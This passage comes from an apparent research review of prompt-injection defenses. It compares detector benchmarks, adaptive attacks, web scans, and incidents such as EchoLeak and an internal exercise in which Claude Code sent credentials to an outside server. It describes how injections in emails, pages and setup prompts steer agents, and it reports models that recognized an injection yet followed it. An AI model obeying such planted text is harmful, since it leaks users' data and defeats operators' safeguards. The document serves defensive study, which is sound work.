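| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Dong and colleagues' probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

On both models, PIShield and J-Lens were better at detecting attacks that failed than attacks that worked, while the other three detectors were better at detecting attacks that worked. PIShield had the highest overall ROC-AUC on Gemma, 0.935, but 72% of the attacks on Gemma failed, so this figure mostly reflects how well it detected attacks that the model resisted without its help.

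Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection leaves a clear trace and is easy for the main model to reject. A subtler one may leave a weaker trace but influence the answer more. Attention Tracker comes closer to measuring that influence, because a model that follows a planted instruction has to use it when composing a response.

Other results also show that recognizing an attack is different from resisting it. Dong and colleagues examined 634 steps in which an agent running on Qwen3-8B had read an injection and their probe had detected it. In 47.0% of these steps, the agent explicitly recognized the risk but did not defend itself. The BASIS probe for the presence of an injection separated attacks from clean prompts perfectly on six models, but its ROC-AUC was only 0.707 when Qin and colleagues used it to predict which attacks would succeed. The probe they had trained to predict success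 reached 0.953.

A probe may also learn something other than what its developers intended. Gupta and Tembey cite Fomin (2026), who found that probes can learn to recognize which dataset an example came from and do much worse on datasets left out of training. They also cite a study that found a probe's excellent score could be due to the length or position of the text. Gupta and Tembey's own comparison has a similar weakness, because successful and unsuccessful attacks may differ in wording, length or source.

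The researchers also replaced some failed attacks with modified versions that worked, each with a similar directive added at the end. These made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, enough to affect the result, but only 53 of 800 on Qwen. Attention Tracker showed almost the same difference on both models, so the added wording probably isn't the main explanation. The study covers only two models of similar size and puts every prompt in one explicit format, and the researchers had to adapt some of the methods to fit that format.

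### Flagging every instruction

A detector can flag any instruction in material that is supposed to contain only data, so that it doesn't have to judge whether the instruction is hostile. InstructDetector, published by Wen and colleagues in 2025, takes this approach. According to Gupta and Tembey, it looks for instructions in outside content by combining the main model's internal vectors with gradients, which measure how small changes to the model's parameters would affect its output. CommandSans, also from 2025, edits tool results to remove instructions addressed to an AI system and leaves the surrounding text in place.

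Biswas recommends training detectors to flag any planted instruction, regardless of how harmful it sounds. This could catch the harmless-sounding commands that Prompt Guard 2 missed. A request to translate an answer is an instruction even if it is harmless, so the detector doesn't need to recognize a scam or a phrase from a known attack. Developers can also train the detector on ordinary instructions, which are far more plentiful and varied than examples of real attacks.

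A detector that flags every instruction in data will also flag legitimate ones. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 tool results, of which 10 contain an injection and 300 contain an instruction that the user wants it to follow, such as the setup steps for a program. A detector that recognized instructions perfectly would flag all 310. Only about 3% of its alarms would be attacks, and its false-positive rate would also be about 3% (300/9,990). Better training couldn't lower that rate, because the detector would already be doing what it was trained to do. It would need to know the user's task to tell which instructions are legitimate.

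Gupta and Tembey report that defenses that looked effective on fixed tests blocked helpful instructions from outside sources when tested on AgentDyn, a benchmark of changing agent tasks. Removing only the instruction does less damage than blocking the whole document, but it can still remove something the user needs. If the user asks for a summary of a manager's email, the most important sentence may be the one that tells staff what to do by Friday.

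Researchers also disagree about which harmless instructions a detector should flag. Biswas left out many of BIPIA's commands, such as requests to recommend a book, because a detector is arguably right to give them a low score. Including them had made the detectors look worse than they were. But harmless instructions are hard to separate from attacks. *Confidently Wrong* lists translating a response as another harmless instruction, yet its main tests count commands to change the language of the answer as attacks. A detector of all instructions would flag both requests. That would be correct if the user had asked only for a summary of the document, but wrong if the user had asked the assistant to answer the requests in it.

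The approach is most useful where outside text should not contain instructions for the model, as in the political discussions or an assistant that only classifies product reviews. It doesn't work for users' own messages, which are normally instructions. It also might not catch the statement in Wei and colleagues' third case, which influenced the agent without telling it to do anything.

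## Tests with attackers who adapt

The benchmarks and wording experiments used attacks that researchers had chosen in advance. A real attacker whose first email fails can send another. In an adaptive test, the attacker tries an attack, sees how the system responds, and revises the attack.

### Knowledge, feedback and number of tries

Adaptive tests differ in how much the attacker knows about the defense. The attacker may know nothing about it, know which classifier the operator uses, or have a copy of that classifier.

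The tests also differ in the feedback the attacker gets. An attacker who sees the classifier's score can learn that a change lowered it from 0.98 to 0.91, even though the classifier blocked both versions. An attacker who sees only "blocked" learns much less. The number of tries can range from a handful to thousands.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google report, notes that earlier research on attacks against machine learning found that fixed tests gave a false sense of security. It says that researchers often still use fixed tests for language models because adaptive attacks are complicated and expensive to run.

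Researchers also define "attack success rate" differently, so the same defense can look strong by one definition and weak by another. Google's attack programs had to find a single text that worked in many conversations. Against Gemini 2.0 with no defenses, at least one of three programs always found a text that worked in over 70% of the test conversations. Other researchers count a scenario as a success if any of many tries works, or divide the successful tries by all tries.

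### DataFilter: 1.2% on fixed attacks, 83% on adaptive ones

Like CommandSans, DataFilter removes instructions from outside text and keeps the rest, but it also uses the user's request to decide what to remove. Wang, Chen and colleagues built it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B (*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, 2025), so it is about a hundred times the size of Prompt Guard's encoder. It writes a cleaned copy of the untrusted data instead of classifying it, and the main model receives that copy in place of the original.

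The training data came from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, about 19,000 of which have accompanying data. Wang and colleagues inserted an instruction from one example into the data of another, at the start, the end or a random point. The correct output, x_clean, was the data without the insertion, and training minimized

−log p(x_clean | u, x)

which is small when the filter gives a high probability to the correct copy. They also included unaltered data, so that the filter would learn to leave harmless text alone. Early versions sometimes removed an injection and then made up a continuation of the text. To discourage this, the team cut some of the training texts short and trained the filter to stop where they stopped.

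A preliminary version that didn't receive the user's request stopped every attack in AgentDojo, but only by deleting everything that looked like an instruction. Such a filter would also delete the week's to-do list from a harmless email in AgentDojo.

Wang and colleagues compared the finished filter with other defenses. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the main model can recognize it, sandwich prompting repeats the user's request after that text, and PromptArmor asks GPT-4.1 to find injections and then removes them. The fixed attacks came in four styles, and the table gives each defense's worst result:

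| Defense | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 100% | 81.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 35.7% | 94% | 71.1% |
| Spotlighting | 32.1% | 99% | 77.3% |
| Sandwich prompting | 21.8% | 95% | 82.5% |
| PromptArmor | 2.5% | 93% | 72.2% |
| DataFilter | 1.2% | 83% | 79.4% |

The adaptive attacker used a language model to revise its attacks and had information about both the system and its defenses. Wang and colleagues call this an unrealistic but useful worst case. DataFilter did best but still failed in most scenarios. The fixed test was also a poor guide to how much the defenses differed. PromptArmor did far better than Prompt Guard on fixed attacks but only one percentage point better against the adaptive attacker.

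Wang and colleagues also wrote attacks aimed specifically at DataFilter. On AgentDojo, these succeeded in 15.7% of cases without the filter and in none with it. On a second benchmark, also with GPT-4o as the main model, the filter lowered their success rate from 72.2% to 1.0%. The attackers knew about the defense but couldn't revise their attacks after a failure. Knowing about DataFilter was therefore not enough to defeat it, and feedback and repeated tries probably contributed a lot to the program's 83%.

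Prompt Guard's result on fixed attacks is hard to reconcile with Meta's. Meta reported that the same model prevented 81.2% of AgentDojo attacks and reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%. In this test, it reduced the success of the strongest fixed attack by only 16%, from 42.5% to 35.7%, and the agent completed 10 percentage points fewer tasks. A different threshold can't explain both differences, because a lower one would catch more attacks but also block more harmless text. The two teams may have used different attacks or agents.

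The attack program came from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The paper's own adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. They also succeeded 96% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a main model trained to put the user's instructions above those in data. In a fixed test, only 2% of attacks had succeeded against it.

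### Nine ways to protect a secret

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studied direct injection. The team put three secrets, including a login token, into a system prompt and tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. The researchers came from the University of Michigan and Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

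The attacker and the defended model both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The attacker suspected that the prompt contained credentials but didn't know their values. It sent 10 messages per round, received the replies, and used them to write the next 10. Each reply got a score for what it leaked: 0.30 for each secret, 0.10 for the assistant's name, and 0.05 for each long phrase copied from the system prompt. A reply that revealed all three secrets therefore scored at least 0.90. Except for the undefended model, which failed almost immediately, each configuration ran until a reply reached that score or 500 rounds had passed:

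| Defense | Round in which a reply scored 0.90 |
|---|---|
| Screening of input by rules and a classifier | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | 84 |
| Priority levels stated in the prompt | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the user's text | 277 |
| Filter on the model's output | Never |
| All of these combined | Never |
| All except the output filter | Never |

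Input screening failed first, after about 390 attacks. This is weak evidence about small classifiers, because the classifier was Gemini 2.5 Pro itself with a screening prompt. The table also gives only one campaign for each defense, so the gap between rounds 39 and 49 could easily be chance. The priority levels were only wording in the prompt, so their failure doesn't show how well instruction-hierarchy training works.

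The number of rounds greatly affected the results. For the model with security rules before and after the user's text, the worst leak scored 0.05 after 25 rounds and 0.95 by round 277. Scores usually stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped in a single round, so a short test would have given little warning.

Deep and colleagues conclude that applications should enforce security with ordinary code, because the output filter alone leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. That result is partly a consequence of how they measured leaks. The filter blocked any reply that contained text from the system prompt, and the scoring looked for much the same text. As they acknowledge, a reply that disclosed a secret in altered form could have passed the filter and still not counted as a leak. This kind of filter also needs a list of what to protect, so it doesn't help if the attacker wants an agent to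 delete a file.

Input screening combined with prompt instructions, without an output filter, did better than the paper's conclusion suggests. The combination leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but the highest score was 0.10. A single secret would have scored 0.30, so no secret appeared in a form the scoring could detect. Each defense had failed alone, but together they protected the secrets for 500 rounds.

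### The LLMail-Inject contest

Microsoft and its partners tested several detectors in a public contest, described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants submitted 461,640 emails to a simulated assistant, trying to make it send a particular message without the user's permission.

Participants knew how the defenses worked, but not the system prompt or the exact names of the tools. They never saw the assistant's reply. After each submission, they learned whether the assistant had retrieved the email, whether a defense had detected it, and whether the assistant had called the tool with the right details. They could try as often as they liked, with no penalty for failure.

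One defense was Prompt Shield, a text classifier that Microsoft uses in its products. Another was TaskTracker, a probe that compares a language model's internal activations before and after it reads outside text. A third was a language model prompted to judge whether an email contained an injection. The contest also included spotlighting and a combination of all the defenses.

The table combines several measures from the first phase. The share of successful teams is for the level in which the assistant also had to disclose a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the main model. The number of tries is an average over all levels for teams that eventually succeeded. Recall covers 25,323 attacks that made the assistant call the tool. The false-positive rate comes from 1,000 real emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company:

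| Defense | Teams that succeeded | Tries before first success | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% | 0.0% |
| TaskTracker, several versions | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1–94.9% | 4.0–5.7% |
| Language-model judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% | 5.0% |
| All defenses | 16.6% | – | – | 10.0% |

The text classifier was the easiest detector to beat. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that it couldn't distinguish attacks from the instructions in ordinary work email. However, it raised no false alarms on the Enron emails, while the judge flagged one in twenty. A lower threshold might have made the classifier harder to beat, at the expense of some false alarms. The number of tries also varied widely between teams. They needed 89 on average to beat the classifier, but the standard deviation was 426, so a few teams must have needed far more.

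Fewer than 1% of submissions in the first phase succeeded completely, partly because a team might submit hundreds of failures before finding something that worked. Teams also made some submissions only to find out what the defenses would flag.

The detectors still stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. About 24,400 submissions made the assistant send the right message to the right address, and a detector had flagged 21,400 of them, or 88%. Detected submissions triggered the tool 19% of the time, compared with 4% for undetected ones. Part of this difference is because some undetected submissions weren't real attacks. But the difference also fits Meta's suggestion that text strong enough to control the main model tends to be easier for a classifier to spot.

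For the second phase, the organizers strengthened the defenses and added a blocklist of earlier attacks and their paraphrases. No submission beat all the defenses combined when they protected GPT-4o-mini. The organizers changed several defenses at once and had only 218 new participants, compared with 621 in the first phase, so it isn't clear which change helped most. The new attacks were harder for the text classifier to detect, and its original version caught only 42.5% of those that triggered the tool. One version of TaskTracker improved from 88.1% to 99.8%.

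Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed attacks from the contest on models that had not taken part. Meta SecAlign, which had allowed less than 5% of attacks on earlier benchmarks, allowed 32% of the replayed ones. The replayed attacks were also a fixed list, but people had refined them against working defenses, which made them a harder test than attacks written from templates.

### The chance of success after many tries

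If each try has a probability p of success, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1% and 100 tries, this is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%.

Anthropic reports about 0.1% for a single try against Claude Opus 4.7, and 5–6% after 100 adaptive tries, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older model from another Gray Swan test, which used very strong attacks:

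| Model | One try | Number of tries | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

Attackers who learned from their failures did worse than the formula predicts. Rounding could fully explain this for Opus 4.7, because a true rate of 0.055% would round to 0.1% and give 5.4% after 100 tries. Rounding can't explain the last result for Opus 4.5.

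A more likely explanation for those results is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If each try had a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the rest, the average success rate for one try would be 4.7%. Attacks would have succeeded at least once in 34% of scenarios after 10 tries and 63% after 100, close to the reported figures. Other mixtures would fit too, but a single value of p doesn't describe every scenario.

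The formula can also be too optimistic because it assumes that p stays the same. Deep and colleagues' attacker had almost no success for hundreds of rounds and then extracted everything at once, so a success rate for one try can't replace a test with many tries. For a newer model, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes attack success rates of 0.2% for one try and 2.0% within 15. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries but only 66% at the largest budget.

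### Persistent and casual attackers

Willison (2025) is deeply suspicious of companies that advertise guardrails as catching 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade". He repeats his 2022 objection about the 1% of attacks that get past a filter that catches 99%.

If an attacker makes 14 independent tries against a classifier that misses 5% of attacks, there is a 51% chance that at least one gets past. If the main model obeys only one in ten of the attacks that reach it, the attacker needs 139 tries for an even chance of success, which would be tedious by hand but is easy to automate.

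Nasr and colleagues defeated every detector they tested, but they still consider detectors useful because they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. If 1,000 people each copy a known injection into one email and never try again, a classifier with 95% recall on those attacks stops 950 of them. Willison's objection doesn't apply to these senders, because none of them is searching for the remaining 5%. It applies to a determined attacker with a valuable target, and if a single success would be a disaster, stopping the other 950 attacks helps little.

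Adaptive tests may also give attackers more help than they would get in practice. Participants in LLMail-Inject learned immediately whether a detector had flagged their email, but someone who writes to a stranger's assistant may never find out why nothing happened. An operator who investigates alarms could also block a sender after the first few, long before the 89 tries that successful teams needed on average against Prompt Shield. These obstacles matter less with a public classifier such as Prompt Guard, because an attacker can test thousands of versions on a private copy and see the exact score for each before sending one email. The attacker would still have to guess the application's system prompt and how its main model would respond.

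## Evidence from deployed systems

Most people who plant injections on the web don't seem to test and revise them the way attackers in adaptive tests do. They reuse a small set of phrases and often leave the injections in place for a year or more. Injections are also much rarer in practice than in benchmarks, and many real ones aren't meant to harm anyone.

### Counting injections on the open web

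*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports the scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that Damianakis and Psounis cite. The scan used about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which covered 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

They considered machine-learning detectors but found them too expensive for a scan of this size. Even at the price Groq charges for Prompt Guard 2, screening 1.2 billion pages of 10,000 tokens would cost about $480,000. The team searched for 3,963 phrases instead. It collected typical injection phrases from research papers and security reports, then varied their wording. Two reviewers then sorted the matches, asking whether each one worked as an instruction to an automated reader or only quoted or explained one:

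| | Matched a phrase | Confirmed as injections |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences | 27,860 | 12,075 |
| Pages | 20,350 | 9,676 |
| Hosts | 999 | 285 |

More than half of the matches were false alarms, such as tutorials, code examples and news articles about prompt injection. The search did even worse on the pages themselves, where at most 30% of the matches were injections. The overall rate was higher because the team automatically counted every match in an HTTP header, the technical information a server sends before a page, as an injection. Headers supplied at least 5,408 of the confirmed cases. Shire and Kim's keyword rules had the same difficulty with harmless prompts about security.

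About one page in 124,000 contained an injection. An agent that mostly visits well-known sites would probably encounter fewer, because injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites and much more common outside the top 100,000. Rates were higher on job listing, web hosting and shopping sites, including some popular ones, and lower on banking and air travel sites.

To learn more about the injections, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 from Censys and Shodan, which index servers connected to the internet. Of the 15,387 injections in the combined collection, 99% openly tried to replace the model's current task. Fifty-four templates, or sentences with a few interchangeable words, accounted for 95% of the collection.

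These figures are weaker evidence than they seem for detectors such as Prompt Guard 2, which looks for explicit attempts to override instructions. The team searched for phrases that cancel earlier instructions, so it mostly found injections that contain them, which partly explains the 99%. The search would usually have missed the harmless-sounding commands that Prompt Guard 2 missed in Biswas's experiment, as well as false statements like the one that misled Wei and colleagues' agent.

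The search would also miss most injections in other languages, in disguised or unfamiliar wording, or inside images. Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media, and would miss injections that a site shows only to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues therefore treat their count as a lower bound. They also cite a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found disguised injections in its own traffic data, so at least some injections of the kinds the search would miss do exist.

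### What the injections were for

The reviewers also classified the injections by apparent purpose. One injection could have several:

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Replace the task for no clear reason | 2,632 |
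| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Site operators had placed 78% of the injections on their own sites, and much of this text seems to be aimed at programs that copy web content. A notice telling AI systems not to reuse a biography is an instruction to the model, but it isn't obvious that a classifier should block the page, since a user who wants a summary would then not get one. Someone using a classifier mainly to guard against theft would be looking for 13 injections on 10 pages, so even an excellent classifier would raise nearly all its alarms about something else.

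Few of the people who write these injections appear to revise them in response to defenses. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. A classifier can learn such stable, repetitive wording from examples, which supports the argument that a small model can detect it.

To find out whether the injections worked, the team asked 13 language models to summarize pages containing 100 distinct ones. Each model received every page in four formats, giving 5,200 responses, which the researchers checked by hand:

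| Models | Followed the injection | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|
| Small, open | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium, open | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| Large, open | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Closed | 0.6% | 25.1% |

Across all models, 81 responses (1.6%) followed the injection. The rate was highest, at 8.0%, for small models given plain text. About 87% of the injections in the full collection were invisible to a person visiting the page. Converting a page to plain text removes the clues that they were hidden, so a classifier that receives only plain text also lacks this evidence.

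Injections succeeded less often in formats that preserved these clues, but partly because some models couldn't process such long inputs and failed to produce a summary. About 20% of outputs for HTML pages and 26% for complete server responses were errors, compared with 0.7% for plain text.

In six cases, a model warned about the injection and followed it anyway, much like the agents in Dong and colleagues' experiment. The test measured only summaries, so its results don't show how often an agent with tools would take a harmful action. No one had refined the injections against these models, which may help explain why the 1.6% success rate is so far below the rates in adaptive tests.

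### Counts by Google and Microsoft

In *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), Google describes searching for prompt injections in several Common Crawl editions, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. Simple searches mostly turned up research papers, educational posts and security articles. Google therefore searched for known phrases first, then used its Gemini model to judge whether each passage belonged on the page, and had people check the results. This resembles the staged screening that Akinrele and Gowda suggest, but an agent can't wait for a human check before reading a page.

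The injections Google found included pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and text meant to keep AI agents away. Attempts to steal data were few and crude, and Google saw little sign of the advanced methods researchers had published in 2025. But injections it classified as malicious increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Khodayari and colleagues point out that Google didn't estimate how common injections were, so the increase may have been from a very small base.

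Microsoft studied a route that neither web scan covered well: "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites, some of which open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that some of these prompts also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. It found over 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. According to Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft*, the researchers reviewed AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic.

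These were ordinary businesses advertising themselves. Their instructions sounded harmless and arrived as part of the user's message, so many classifiers would find them hard to catch. A count of distinct prompts doesn't measure how many people clicked the buttons or how often an assistant followed the instructions.

### EchoLeak and the classifier in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other office programs. An outsider could send an employee an email that Copilot would later retrieve while answering an ordinary question. Copilot could then leak confidential information to the outsider without the employee clicking anything. In Fortune, Goldman (2025) called it the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent.

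Microsoft used a classifier to catch instructions planted in outside text before they reached Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the classifier didn't flag an email containing such instructions. A filter meant to remove outside links from Copilot's answers then failed, as did a restriction on which websites Copilot's interface could contact.

Aim reported the flaw privately in January 2025. Microsoft released a first fix in April, but new problems surfaced in May, and The Decoder reports that a complete repair took about five months. Microsoft made the final fix on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalog of software flaws. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives Microsoft's severity rating as 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability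 Database's as 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

Reddy and Gujral describe changes that remove certain links and images from outside content before Copilot reads it. They add that Microsoft reportedly let organizations stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. These measures can help even when the classifier doesn't recognize an attack.

EchoLeak shows that a deployed classifier can miss a working injection, but one email isn't enough to estimate a miss rate. The attack also shows why operators can't assume that several defenses will fail independently, because Aim's researchers found a way past each one and combined these bypasses in the same email.

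Other Copilot flaws have followed. One let an unauthorized attacker obtain information over a network, and Microsoft has fully fixed it, according to the company's record for CVE-2026-42824. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Microsoft patched another, discovered by the security company Varonis, in which a specially made link could carry an injection into Copilot and expose the user's data.

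### A hostile prompt from a trusted user

EchoLeak started with a stranger's email, but an attacker can also persuade a user to deliver the injection. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested the company's defenses by emailing an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step would send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. The employee ran it. In 25 repeated runs, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

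Anthropic explains that its model-based defenses rely heavily on what the user wants, so when the user types the instruction, "there's nothing anomalous for a classifier to catch." A detector of indirect injections can compare a planted command with the user's request, but here the command was part of the request. AlignmentCheck would face the same problem because it judges an agent's actions against the user's goal. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same instructions would also have followed them.

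A classifier that judged actions by their likely harm could still stop Claude from sending credentials to an unfamiliar server, which is dangerous whoever asks for it. But it would also interrupt developers who have a good reason to move credentials. Anthropic concludes that only firm limits would have worked reliably, such as blocking the outgoing connection and storing credentials where Claude can't read them.

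The 25 runs show that this prompt was very effective. The standard 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 80% to 99.9%. The runs don't measure how often hostile prompts succeed in general, or how many employees would have pasted this one.

After the exercise, someone shared the prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack, and a colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The prompt could now reach an agent as an indirect injection. Anthropic added a canary string to the discussion to detect whether an agent picked up the text.

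### Classifiers among other defenses

Companies that use classifiers generally assume that some injections will get through. Microsoft (2025), in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, distinguishes probabilistic defenses, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Its classifier, Prompt Shields, is probabilistic. Microsoft trained it on known attack techniques in several languages and says it updates it continually. Its place among the other defenses is:

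| Aim | Measures | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the main model from obeying planted text | Careful system prompts, spotlighting | Probabilistic |
| Detect planted text | Prompt Shields | Probabilistic |
| Limit what a successful injection can do | Access controls, blocking known ways to send data out | Deterministic |
| Stop risky actions that remain possible | Asking the user for approval | Depends on the user |

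Microsoft says it does not rely on blocking every injection, and that detecting them with certainty is an open research problem. If Prompt Shields flags a text, the application has to block it or respond otherwise, and security staff can compare the alert with other signs of an attack. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to send it. Microsoft's guide for other organizations, *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, advises them to assume that some attacks will succeed and calls traditional input validation insufficient.

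Google takes a similar view of Gemini in Workspace, its office suite. Gavish (2026) writes for the company's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect injection isn't a problem one can "solve" for good, because agents and the content they read keep changing. OpenAI has said much the same.

Anthropic groups its defenses by whether they protect the environment where an agent runs, the model itself, or the outside content the agent can reach. It counts classifiers among the model defenses, along with system prompts, probes and training. Model defenses influence how an agent is likely to act, while restrictions on files and network connections limit the actions available to it. Anthropic also expects to need more classifiers that check saved material when a session starts, because an injection in an agent's long-term memory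 would otherwise return every time the agent loaded that memory.

The consequences of a false alarm depend on where a company puts the classifier. According to Microsoft, when Copilot detects an attack, it blocks a malicious message from the user but only ignores suspicious instructions in retrieved data. Microsoft has since added a filter that acts earlier, in its email security service, Defender for Office 365, and began a public preview in July 2026. According to Microsoft's notice to customers, the filter classifies detected injections as "High Confidence Phish". Microsoft later moved general release from September to October in a revised notice.

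According to O365Reports, a site about Microsoft 365, the filter combines a language model's classification with Defender's existing email signals. It examines hidden text and quoted messages as well as the visible email. If the Defender signals include the sender's identity, they may supply some context that a text-only classifier lacks. But the filter quarantines flagged emails before delivery, so a false alarm withholds an email from the recipient as well as from Copilot. A security newsletter that quotes an attack could be wrongly quarantined.

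Microsoft acknowledges that Prompt Shields may sometimes block legitimate actions, and its Azure product page says that taking account of context reduces false positives. Neither source gives a false-positive rate. In the LLMail-Inject contest, Microsoft's text classifier flagged none of 1,000 Enron emails, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, the new email filter would quarantine 300 harmless emails a day at a company that receives 100,000. The actual rate could be far lower, but a sample of 1,000 emails is too small to show it.

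Anthropic reports that Claude Code's auto mode catches about 83% of "overeager" actions before they happen. These are actions that go beyond what the user asked for, so the figure doesn't measure how well Anthropic detects prompt injections.

Asking the user for approval has weaknesses too. Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but Anthropic says users pay less attention as the number of requests grows. The employee in the February exercise also approved the hostile prompt, in effect, by running it.

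Firm limits can fail if a company makes them too loose. Outside researchers found that a malicious file could make Claude Cowork upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork's network filter allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the current session's access token. The new rule doesn't depend on recognizing the injection, but someone had to discover the flaw in the old rule first.

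### Why operators see few of their own misses

An operator can find false alarms by reading the flagged texts, but finding misses requires searching the texts that passed. In the earlier example of a company screening a million documents, a person checking the passed documents at random would read about 396,000 for each injection found. Searching for known phrases is faster, but a classifier trained on similar phrases has probably already caught most of the injections this would find.

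Many misses also have no visible effect. If the main model ignores the injection, no harm follows and nobody learns that the classifier failed. If the model obeys, the log may still look normal, which is one reason Anthropic inspects tool results live. An employee affected by EchoLeak would have seen at most what looked like a broken image or link.

Evidence of a prompt injection attack is sometimes on the AI provider's computers rather than the victim's. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that could expose a user's Gmail data after the agent read a malicious email. The agent sent the data from the service's servers, so the user's browser and an employer's monitoring software might not have recorded it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August. There was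 no evidence of a campaign against real users.

Isolating an agent can also hide its activity. Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that limits the damage an agent can do, but customers' security software couldn't monitor what happened inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs later, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

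A company's statement that it knows of no attacks is weaker evidence than it may seem. It still has some value, because once engineers understand a flaw such as EchoLeak, they can search their records for the traces it leaves, which is much easier than looking for unknown attacks.

Most known misses come from people who were looking for them. Aim found EchoLeak, and the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an earlier way to leak data from a Microsoft product. Such reports give a skewed picture of classifiers because the attempts that a classifier blocks usually go unpublished. An operator could get a fairer estimate of its classifier's detection rate by adding harmless test injections to its normal traffic and counting how many are flagged. This estimate would reflect the operator's own emails and documents, but it would cover only the kinds of injection that the testers thought to include.

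## Training the main model to rank its instructions

An injection that gets past a classifier succeeds only if the main model acts on it. Instruction-hierarchy training aims to keep the model from doing so by teaching it which sources of instructions take priority. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) separates this skill from instruction following. A model can follow individual instructions very well and still follow the wrong one when two conflict.

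### Levels of authority

The method of training models to rank their instructions comes from an OpenAI paper, *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). The paper compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program, including a stranger's, with full privileges. It proposed ranking system messages highest, followed by users' messages, the model's own earlier outputs and tool results. OpenAI later added a level for developers below the system level, so the model's provider now outranks the companies that build applications with it.

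The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. Wallace and colleagues call a lower-ranking instruction "aligned" if it fits the goals and rules above it, and "misaligned" otherwise. If the system message sets up a car sales assistant, a customer's request to speak Spanish is aligned and the model should comply. An order to become a gardening helper is misaligned. A question about fluid dynamics is also misaligned because, although it doesn't contradict the system message, it has nothing to do with selling cars. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction and continue its task, or refuse if it can't continue.

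Chat models already received special tokens showing where each message came from. Training has to make the model treat these labels as ranks.

### One conflict, from example to training signal

Suppose a system message forbids an assistant to give product release dates to anyone outside the company. A user asks when a meeting with a supplier will take place. The assistant opens the supplier's email, which gives the time as Tuesday at ten but also orders the assistant to send back the release date of the next phone. A developer could turn this conflict into a training example as follows:

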